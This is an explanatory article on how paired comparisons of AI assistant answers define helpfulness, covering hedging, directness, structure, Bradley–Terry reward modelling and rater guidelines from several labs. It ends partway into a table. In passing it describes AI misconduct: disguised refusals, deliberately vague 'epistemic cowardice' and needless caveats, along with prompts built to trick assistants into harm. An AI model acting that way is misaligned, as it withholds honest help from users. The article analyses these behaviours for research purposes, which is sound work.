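# Defining Helpfulness by Comparing Pairs of AI Responses

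## Helpfulness, side-by-side comparison and four traits of an answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in ordinary language. Each uses a language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The companies that build assistants want helpful answers, and one common way to find out which answers are helpful is to compare them in pairs. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater, who may be paid or a volunteer, reads a prompt (the request to the assistant) and two responses to it, then picks the better response. Raters often don't explain their choices, so anyone who wants to know their reasons has to infer them from many choices.

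### Why "be helpful" leaves so much open

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a tomato plant will survive the night, with a forecast low of 2 °C. Response A is one sentence:

> Yes, your tomato plant will survive a night at 2 °C.

Response B is a list:

> - Whether it survives may depend on the plant's age and how sheltered the spot is.
> - Tomatoes are sensitive to cold, and 2 °C could damage the leaves.
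> - Frost can form at ground level even when the forecast is above freezing.
> - It would be safer to cover the plant or bring it indoors tonight.

Two careful gardeners can both understand the word "helpful", want the assistant to be helpful, and still disagree about the third bullet. One thinks the question called for a yes or a no, the plant will very probably live, and the warning makes the answer harder to find. The other points out that a forecast gives the air temperature some way above the soil, that the ground can be colder on a clear, still night, and that frost kills tomatoes.

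The published guidance from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, narrows this disagreement but doesn't end it. Anthropic rejects "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and wants Claude to avoid unnecessary warnings and caveats. It also wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey exactly as much confidence as it has. Both gardeners could agree with all of this and still disagree about which caveats are necessary.

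The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, comes closer to a usable test (OpenAI, 2025). Its rule of thumb is that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. (OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes*, 2026.) The rule supports including the frost warning, since a warned gardener might go out and cover the plants with a blanket. But the gardeners disagree about how likely frost must be to justify the warning, and the rule doesn't specify a figure.

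More detailed wording has the same problem. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, gave its raters a five-level helpfulness scale. A response earns the top mark if, among other things, it answers directly, handles nuance appropriately and avoids irrelevant content. One gardener would count the frost warning as nuance and the other would count it as irrelevant content.

Disagreement of this sort is common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels cover every kind of dispute, not just disputes about caveats, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much conscientious readers can disagree.

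### One comparison, from prompt to recorded choice

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free public website, now called Arena, that uses the simplest form of this procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for the better answer, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, it gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

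The site asks visitors to compare two answers rather than mark each out of ten because, according to Chiang and colleagues, a consistent grading standard is hard to set across so many people. Two visitors might give the same answer a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such choices, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

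Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. On a five-point scale, 1 means the first response is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means the second is much better. Anthropic's early work used eight points. An even number has no midpoint, so the rater has to lean one way. Lambert notes that Anthropic and others still reduced the scale to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training on it. A rater who found Response A slightly preferable and a rater who found Response B useless would therefore leave the same record, consisting of the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

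The record is also purely relative, since the chosen answer was only preferred to the one beside it, and both may have been wrong. A vote for A remains valid data even if the tomato plant dies overnight.

### Four traits and how to measure them

Directness means answering the question asked, early and without detours. OpenAI's illustration is a question about the capital of France, where the Spec approves of a sentence naming Paris and faults a paragraph that begins with French history and cuisine. A reader can check directness by finding the first sentence that answers the question. The detours are harder to count. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) offers a formula for prompts where a brief answer is best:

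excess length = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the response in characters and B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer to that prompt. If Response A is the shortest sufficient answer, at 52 characters, then Response B is about 230 characters too long. But someone has to decide what counts as sufficient. If a sufficient answer must mention frost, Response A falls short but still scores a perfect zero, because the formula does not penalise missing content.

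A language model can instead grade wordiness against what the question needs. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instructs the grader to use a scale from 0 (too brief) to 4 (too wordy), with 2 as the default. To give any other score, the grader must name specific missing information or specific unnecessary content. Bullet points and headers do not count as wordiness, which keeps this measure separate from the next trait.

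Structure is how a response is laid out using headings, lists, bold text and paragraphs. It is the easiest of the four traits to measure because assistants usually format their responses in Markdown, which marks bold text and bullets with plain symbols that a program can count. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counted them and found that many of Claude's responses had no bold text or headers, while ChatGPT tended to bold the key points in its lists. Response B has four list items and Response A has none, but a count like this ignores whether the user wanted a list. For each comparison, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore had a model label whether the query asked for a list, whether the chosen response was one, and whether the rejected response was one.

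Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "it depends", whether or not the doubt is warranted. Researchers usually measure it with a word list. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) scored models' explanations of their verdicts on personal dilemmas. They subtracted the number of tentative words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", from the number of confident ones, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and calculated the result per 100 words. A negative score means tentative prose. Response B has 52 words and no confident markers, so it scores about −3.8 if the list includes "may" and "could". It scores −5.8 if the list also includes "can", although "frost can form at ground level" is a plain statement of fact. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that hedge words are precise markers of uncertainty, but that detecting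 them depends heavily on the subject area and that existing methods do not separate a show of hesitancy from real doubt.

Expressed uncertainty is a statement of how sure the model is, in words ("probably") or as a probability ("80%"). It overlaps with hedging, since "probably" is both, but a response can hedge without indicating how likely anything is. Response B hedges in its first two bullets, with "may" and "could", but none of its four bullets gives the plant's chances of survival. Numbers are easier to extract and compare than words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people have used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Even so, OpenAI's default is conversational wording, with percentages only on request.

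### Warranted doubt, empty hedging and refusal

Checking whether a doubt is warranted requires comparing the stated confidence with the facts, not just counting words. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should turn out true. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one outcome can't establish it.

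A second approach compares the wording with the model's consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a model find the uncertainty phrase, if any, in each sentence of a response. They then asked the original model the same question several more times and estimated its confidence in each sentence as the share of new responses that did not contradict it. Averaging these estimates over every sentence with "I think" gives the confidence that goes with "I think" for that model on that kind of task.

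Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, these averages were fairly stable within a set but changed between sets. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting confidence from the phrase rose from 0.11 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the questions came from a different set. Most models' phrases fell in a fairly consistent order, but for many, much of that order came from the contrast between hedged and plain sentences. So a model's "probably" is somewhat informative, but less than a reader might assume, and its meaning varies with the subject.

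Four other replies to the gardener show how hedging, expressing uncertainty and refusing differ. "Every plant is different, so it may or may not make it" is only hedging. "It will probably survive, but a clear sky could bring ground frost" gives an answer, a degree of confidence and the reason for doubt. "I don't know, because I can't tell how exposed the plant is" expresses uncertainty and gives no answer. "I can't help with gardening questions" is a refusal, and it gives no information about the plant or the model's confidence. The first reply can also be a disguised refusal. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when their purpose is to avoid controversy, and it wants Claude to be open about declining a task.

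OpenAI's Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. Hedging therefore makes a right answer less helpful but a wrong one less harmful. Because Response A is confident, it ranks first if the plant lives and last if it dies. A rater who votes in the evening doesn't know whether the plant will live, and can judge only the wording.

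### What a vote for Response A leaves open

Suppose the rater picks A. A is shorter and more confident than B, opens with the answer, and uses plain prose instead of a list. Any of these traits could explain the vote equally well. The rater might also know about tomatoes and find B's second bullet alarmist. A developer would need to know the reason to decide what to change. If the rater preferred A because it was short, a shorter answer could still include the frost warning. But if A's confidence decided the vote, the warning itself was the problem, and a model trained on that vote will learn to leave warnings out.

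Collecting more votes does not help separate the effects of traits that usually occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from a French arena, where responses with more headers also tended to have more bold text and lists. An increase of one standard deviation in headers was associated with 22% higher odds of winning when headers were considered alone, but only 9% higher odds after accounting for the other formatting features. Separating the traits requires pairs in which they do not occur together, such as a confident list against a hedged sentence, or two versions of one response that differ in a single respect.

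### Training, ranking and the AI judge

Developers use the choices in two ways. For training, they gather prompts, response pairs and the choices between them into a collection called preference data. They use it to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, higher for responses that resemble the chosen ones. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts one step before these, because the process has to start from a language model that can already follow a user's questions. The ambiguity of the tomato vote enters the assistant through the single score. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that this score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format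 and length into one number, along with the culture of the raters and the interface they used.

Each vote counts as a win for the model that wrote the chosen response, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model ranks the models based on their wins and losses.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare two responses or score one. Unlike a reward model, it follows written instructions and can explain its verdict. It may also favor different qualities in an answer than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed two people and five AI judges 30 pairs of responses, each with one response in Markdown formatting and one without. The people chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, too small a sample to distinguish that result from an even split. Four of the five AI judges chose it almost every time.

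On less one-sided material, AI judges match human labels best where people agree with each other. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* also compared an AI judge with its five human labellers. On a two-way version of the labels, the judge's agreement with the most common human label was 0.93 where all five people agreed and about 0.76 where only two did.

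## How choices between pairs become scores and weights

To get scores from records that show only which response won, a developer has to assume something about how the choices were made. The usual assumption long predates language models and comes from work on handwriting, chess and food.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. His starting point was inconsistency. Someone who compares the same two specimens on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a usual value, and that the person picks whichever specimen looks better at the time. If the usual values are close, the choice flips often. If they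 are far apart, it almost never does. The proportion of choices that go each way therefore gives the distance between the specimens:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the usual values of each specimen's perceived excellence, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much it fluctuates. The correlation r accounts for the reader's mood, since a reader feeling generous may think better of both specimens. x₁₂ is the share of choices that went to specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

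If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which simplify the law by adding assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets r to zero and assumes that every specimen fluctuates equally. With that fluctuation as the unit, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, and a specimen that wins 76% of the time is one unit better than the other. Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but experimenters can still test the scale. If A is one unit above B and B is one unit above C, then A should beat C about 92% of the time.

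Equal fluctuation is a strong assumption. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through an example with three specimens that fluctuate by different amounts. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, yet one gap is 1.5 times as large as the other. The two tomato answers could easily fluctuate by different amounts too. A reader would probably see a one-line "yes" much the same way on any day, but might find four qualified bullets thorough one day and evasive the next.

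Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law applies ideally to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. AI developers rarely run this kind of experiment. Their preference data usually comes from many raters, often with a single vote on each pair.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste and smell tests, where there is no natural scale and tasters tire quickly. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in the late 1920s.) Every item has a positive strength. If A's strength is u and B's is v, then A's chance of winning is its share of the total:

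P(A beats B) = u / (u + v)

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. So let the scores a and b be the logarithms of u and v. Substitute exp(a) for u and exp(b) for v, then divide the top and bottom by exp(a):

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

From here on, σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

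In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect more than twenty justifications for this curve. One of the simplest concerns odds. Suppose A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C. If odds multiply, A should be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the formula above. Using the normal curve instead of the logistic one gives Thurstone's Case V. Hamilton and his co-authors note that the two usually fit almost identically in practice.

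A statistician fits the model by finding the strengths at which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Bradley's example is a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, and the fitted strengths imply about 116 wins. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 give version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4. In the same way, a leaderboard can rank two AI models that have never been compared directly, provided a chain of other comparisons connects them.

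The method can't give a finite score to an item that always wins, because raising the item's score always improves the fit to the data. This includes a response that has won its only comparison. So a developer with one vote on the tomato question can't learn much from fitting a separate score to each answer.

### Training a reward model on the choices

A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from the text. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Because the same network scores every response, a vote on answers about tomatoes also changes the scores of answers about basil, and the model can score text that no rater has seen.

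Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from the formula above. The model's probability for a recorded choice is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm lets the contributions of different votes add up, and a minus sign turns the quantity into a loss, something to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

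Suppose the rater chose Response A. If the model already scores A half a point above B, it gave this choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If it scores A half a point below B, the probability is 38% and the loss is 0.97. Each training step raises A's score relative to B's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rater choosing B, which is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore barely change the model.

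The loss doesn't depend on how strongly the rater preferred A. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to change this by requiring a larger score gap where raters had a strong preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished at scale.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, applied this loss to rankings. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share a response, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved the problem. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of raters outside the training group 69.6% of the time. The training raters agreed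 with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

### Scores without a zero point

Add the same constant c to both scores and the difference stays the same:

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

So every probability and loss also stays the same. In a reward model, the constant can even differ between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. If the best tomato answer scores 3 and the best answer to a tax question scores 1, the comparisons alone are no evidence that the tomato answer is better.

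Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and chose one specimen as zero. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that responses written by its raters averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average reward of the assistant's current responses, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. These zero points are all conventions, and under the last one, about half of a terrible assistant's answers will probably have positive scores.

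So a developer can't tell from even a 90% win rate whether an answer is good enough. The developer has to ask raters that separately. OpenAI had its raters give each response an overall quality mark from 1 to 7 and record whether it failed to follow the instruction or made up facts.

### From one score to a weight for each trait

To find out what raters liked, replace the single score with a weighted sum of traits:

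score = w₁ × (trait 1) + w₂ × (trait 2) + …

The constant cancels as before, so the chance that A beats B depends only on the traits in which they differ:

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁ × (difference in trait 1) + w₂ × (difference in trait 2) + …)

This is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and any statistics package can estimate the weights. Each w is a criterion weight, which measures how much a trait raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry credits this version of the model to A. Springall. Arena adjusts its leaderboard using a regression of this kind with style features, and researchers have estimated such weights from large collections of votes.

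In the tomato example, each trait, hedging or bullets, counts as 1 if a response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights here are invented: −0.4 for hedging and +0.3 for bullets. Response A has neither trait and scores 0. Response B has both and scores −0.1. A therefore wins with probability σ(0.1), or about 52.5%.

| Response A's opponent | Opponent's score | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, with bullets (Response B) | −0.1 | 52.5% |
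| Hedged, no bullets | −0.4 | 59.9% |
| Unhedged, with bullets | +0.3 | 42.6% |

These imaginary raters care about both traits. Hedging cuts a response's odds of winning by a third, and bullets raise them by 35%. The two effects nearly cancel, so someone who saw only the first row would conclude that raters hardly care about either trait.

It takes about 1,500 votes on A against B to distinguish 52.5% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence. Even a million votes would show only that the two weights add up to −0.1. Weights of −0.1 and 0 would fit just as well as −2 and +1.9. The other two rows separate the weights because each changes only one trait. Their effects are also larger, so around 100 votes are enough to distinguish 59.9% from an even split.

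Food scientists designed experiments this way decades ago. Bradley describes a consumer test of eight coffees that covered every combination of two brew strengths, two roast colours and two brands, so each factor varied separately from the others. Tasters made 26 judgments on each of the 28 possible pairs. The test found clear interactions between pairs of factors, so a coffee's appeal was not just the sum of separate contributions from strength, roast and brand. A weighted sum misses such interactions because it assumes that a trait has the same effect whatever it accompanies. Hedging might likewise be tolerable in a long list but irritating in a one-line answer. An analyst can add a term for the combination, but each extra term needs more data and more varied pairs.

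### Traits that votes cannot weigh

The regression can't estimate a weight for a trait that never differs within a pair. If both answers are always polite, the difference in politeness is always zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. The data would look the same however much raters cared about politeness. This matters when a developer draws both responses from one model, since they will tend to share that model's habits.

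The responses in a pair differ in length and completeness, but the longer one tends to be more complete. If the longer response in every pair is more complete by a proportional amount, putting all the weight on length predicts the votes exactly as well as putting it all on completeness. If the correlation is 0.9, the two weights can be estimated separately, but estimating each as precisely as if the traits were unrelated takes roughly five times as many votes.

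Developers have mostly treated length as a nuisance. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a bias in its preference data towards long, well-structured responses and uses length buckets to balance the pairs before training the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists cruder remedies, such as dividing the reward by the length of the response. These methods can stop a reward model from favouring padding. But if raters chose longer answers because they contained the frost warning, removing the effect of length will also remove some of the credit for the warning. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether raters preferred the length or the warning, so whoever applies the correction is making a judgment about what raters wanted.

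### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose raters see three answers to a question about tomatoes: a plain "yes", a "yes" followed by a sentence about frost, and a bulleted list. Two-thirds prefer the plain answer to the frost answer, two-thirds prefer the frost answer to the list, and two-thirds prefer the list to the plain answer. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the plain answer would have to score higher than the frost answer, the frost answer higher than the list, and the list higher than the plain answer.

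Hamilton and his co-authors give the exact condition that such a circle breaks. For any three items, the Bradley–Terry model requires that

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(A beats C) × P(C beats B) × P(B beats A)

In this example the left side is 8/27 and the right side is 1/27. The model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A developer reading those scores would see no preference between the answers, although there is a clear one in each pair.

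This can happen even when each rater has a consistent order of preference. One might prefer plain, then frost, then list; another frost, then list, then plain; and a third list, then plain, then frost. Combining their votes produces exactly these proportions.

### Pooling raters who want different things

Thurstone was willing to apply his law to a group only if its members were "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen.

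Bradley and Terry's data include a split of this kind. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Judge 1 chose the meat from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and Judge 2 chose it in seven. With the votes combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, close enough that a statistical test found no sign of a preference. A separate test found clear evidence that the judges disagreed. Anyone who kept only the combined votes would have concluded that diet made no difference to the taste.

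Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions they were given. They prove that when raters differ in such ways, Bradley–Terry scores rank the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, they beat the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, so real preference data will follow the rule only approximately.

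An example with five raters shows what the rule does. Three of them rank the plain "yes" first, the frost sentence second and the list third. The other two rank the frost sentence first, the list second and the plain "yes" last. An answer gets a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. The frost sentence wins with 7 points, against 6 for the plain "yes" and 2 for the list, even though a majority prefers the plain "yes" to either alternative.

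That seems a reasonable compromise, since two of the five raters can't stand the plain "yes", but the developer may not know it was made. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences can apply a particular voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's wishes. Raters can also gain by being dishonest under this rule. If the three in the majority pretend to like the frost sentence least, it drops to 4 points, the list rises to 5 and the plain "yes" wins with 6.

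The count also leaves out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from richer families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. As an invented example, suppose reading about the grants is one unit worse for each of 80% of users and ten units better for each of the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five votes go against mentioning the grants, so the assistant learns to leave them out. An assistant could learn to leave out the frost warning for the same reason if most voters keep their tomatoes on a balcony.

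Pooling doesn't always distort the result. If every answer is subject to the same kind of random variation, the scores rank answers in the same order as their average value to raters, so careless clicking may do little harm. Distortion arises when raters disagree about particular answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no statistical method using only anonymous comparisons can recover the correct average order in every case. They don't conclude that averages are always preferable, because a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average.

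They tested the idea on Anthropic's published preference data. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half of the data and the more harmless response in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then had each model score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick an assistant into causing harm. The model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model's scores reflected a mixed standard that neither set of instructions had described.

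Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. When the model was trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, the text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When the data were combined, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict without any labels showing which instructions a rater had followed. In one version, judging each response by the low end of its range reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%. It also lowered accuracy in predicting which response raters found more helpful by two percentage points compared with the ordinary combined model. Developers can use the method to detect disagreement among raters, but someone still has to decide whose preference should count.

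### What a tie may mean

Neither Thurstone's method nor the original Bradley–Terry model allowed ties. Bradley describes two later extensions that do. In one, by Rao and Kupper (1967), a rater declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. In the other, by Davidson (1970), a tie is most likely when the two strengths are equal. In both, a tie is evidence that the items are close. Arena has done much the same by counting a draw as both a win and a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together.

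Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that reading on three sets of Arena votes, totaling about 160,000, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after draws, their predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

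Draws were more closely related to the questions than to the gap between the two models' ratings, which had almost no bearing on them. An AI model rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both name Paris, so a draw is the natural result.

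The improvement in prediction is small, and the ratings are of whole models, so the study doesn't show that a tie is uninformative about the two answers on the screen, which may well be equally good. But a rater could choose a tie on the tomato question because they see no real difference, because they think both answers are useless, or because they dislike B's hedging about as much as they like its bullets. The rater's criteria conflict only in the last case, but the interface records the same tie in all three unless it collects more detail.

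## What raters and AI judges are told to look for

Whether a rater can call the tomato question a tie depends on the developer. OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT raters to mark ties, Nvidia gave its raters no such option, and Anthropic threw out any comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. Developers also decide how raters should treat directness, hedging and structure, usually in instructions that raters read before they see any pairs. Anyone inferring criteria from the raters' choices needs to know those instructions, because raters may pick short answers out of their own preference or because the developer asked them to.

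### Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early helpfulness data. Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. But when Anthropic picked its regular workers, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. A later check found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

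Anthropic gave the workers some guidance in a longer set of instructions on a separate page, which warned against "unnecessary chatter", overconfident advice and invented statistics. For a question about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, Anthropic called "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" a good response, but it preferred one that admitted the same limit and then estimated a few hundred dollars. This example set a fairly precise standard for how responses should express uncertainty. Workers did not always apply the guidance, and they often chose responses with web links that didn't work even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

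OpenAI gave more detailed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reproduces part of those used for its final evaluations, which defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and isn't "overly long or rambling". In an example of misplaced hedging, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail and the response says it's "not totally clear". The response should instead say that she never went to jail.

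OpenAI also told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. But raters should choose a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Gardening is not high-stakes, so a rater should pick Response A if they find it much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, but Response B if they think omitting the frost makes A seriously misleading.

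OpenAI used these priorities only for evaluation. When collecting the training data, it had asked raters to put helpfulness first, so its reward model was trained on a different standard from the one used in the final tests. It also screened raters partly on how well their rankings matched its researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75%.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the standard into parts. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduces a chatbot called Sparrow and 23 rules for it, such as staying on topic, not repeating itself and not pretending to have a body. Each rule is short enough to understand on its own. Raters did two separate jobs. In one, they picked the best of several responses by overall judgment. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then marked how clearly it had done so. DeepMind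 collected 14,576 dialogues of the second kind. It trained one model to predict preferences and another to predict violations, put their outputs on a common scale, and combined them during reinforcement learning:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

This approach leaves less to infer from raters' votes. If Sparrow repeats itself, for example, the rule score can fall for that reason alone. But DeepMind's researchers chose how to combine the parts, so the formula isn't a measure of how much raters cared about each one. None of the 23 rules covers hedging, lists or how confident a response should sound, which left those traits to the raters' overall judgment. Some of the pressure towards brevity came from the length penalty, not from raters. Raters also still disagreed sometimes about whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

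### How HelpSteer turns several opinions into one label

Nvidia has published its instructions with the data they produced, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, and marks each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chooses the better response and records whether it is slightly better, better or much better, which gives a score from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The rater can reject both responses as invalid but can't call them equal, because Nvidia wanted people to look harder for small differences. Finally, the rater writes a reason for the choice. Three to five people judge each pair independently.

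Raters' choice between two responses adds information to the marks. In 45.5% of cases where both responses ended up with the same helpfulness mark, raters still consistently preferred one of them.

Nvidia then combines each pair's scores into one label. Suppose five raters give the tomato pair −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3. Nvidia keeps the three scores closest together, −2, −1 and −1, and rounds their average to −1. The label is therefore "Response A is slightly better", and the two raters who preferred B have no effect on it. Nvidia drops a pair if its three closest scores are more than two points apart, which removed 10% of pairs. It also leaves out of training any pair whose average rounds to zero, which removed 22% of the remainder and left 7,118 pairs.

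Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. This filtering raised it from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. The higher figures describe data selected for agreement, so they are weak evidence that the raters shared a standard. Pairs like the tomato answers, where sensible people disagree over a caveat, are among the most likely to be dropped.

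Nvidia's detailed guidelines may not have raised raw agreement much. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. They deliberately kept the instructions generic, asking about "quality" without defining it. Weighted kappa was 0.43, compared with Nvidia's raw 0.489, and rose to 0.72 once they removed the pairs with the largest disagreements. The comparison is rough because the prompts, raters and scales all differ, but in both projects discarding pairs raised agreement by far more than the difference between the two raw figures.

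*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Nvidia required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Raters could search the web but not use a language model. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.890 after filtering.

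The strength of a preference seems to depend partly on which contractor manages the raters. Ratings from Scale AI clustered around "better" in each direction, while those from Translated clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses.

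### The instructions compared

The non-profit LAION ran Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations. LAION's *Guidelines* rank answers that admit ignorance below correct answers and above incorrect ones. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks giving no answer below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one.

| Instructions | Directness | Doubt and caveats | Structure |
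|---|---|---|---|
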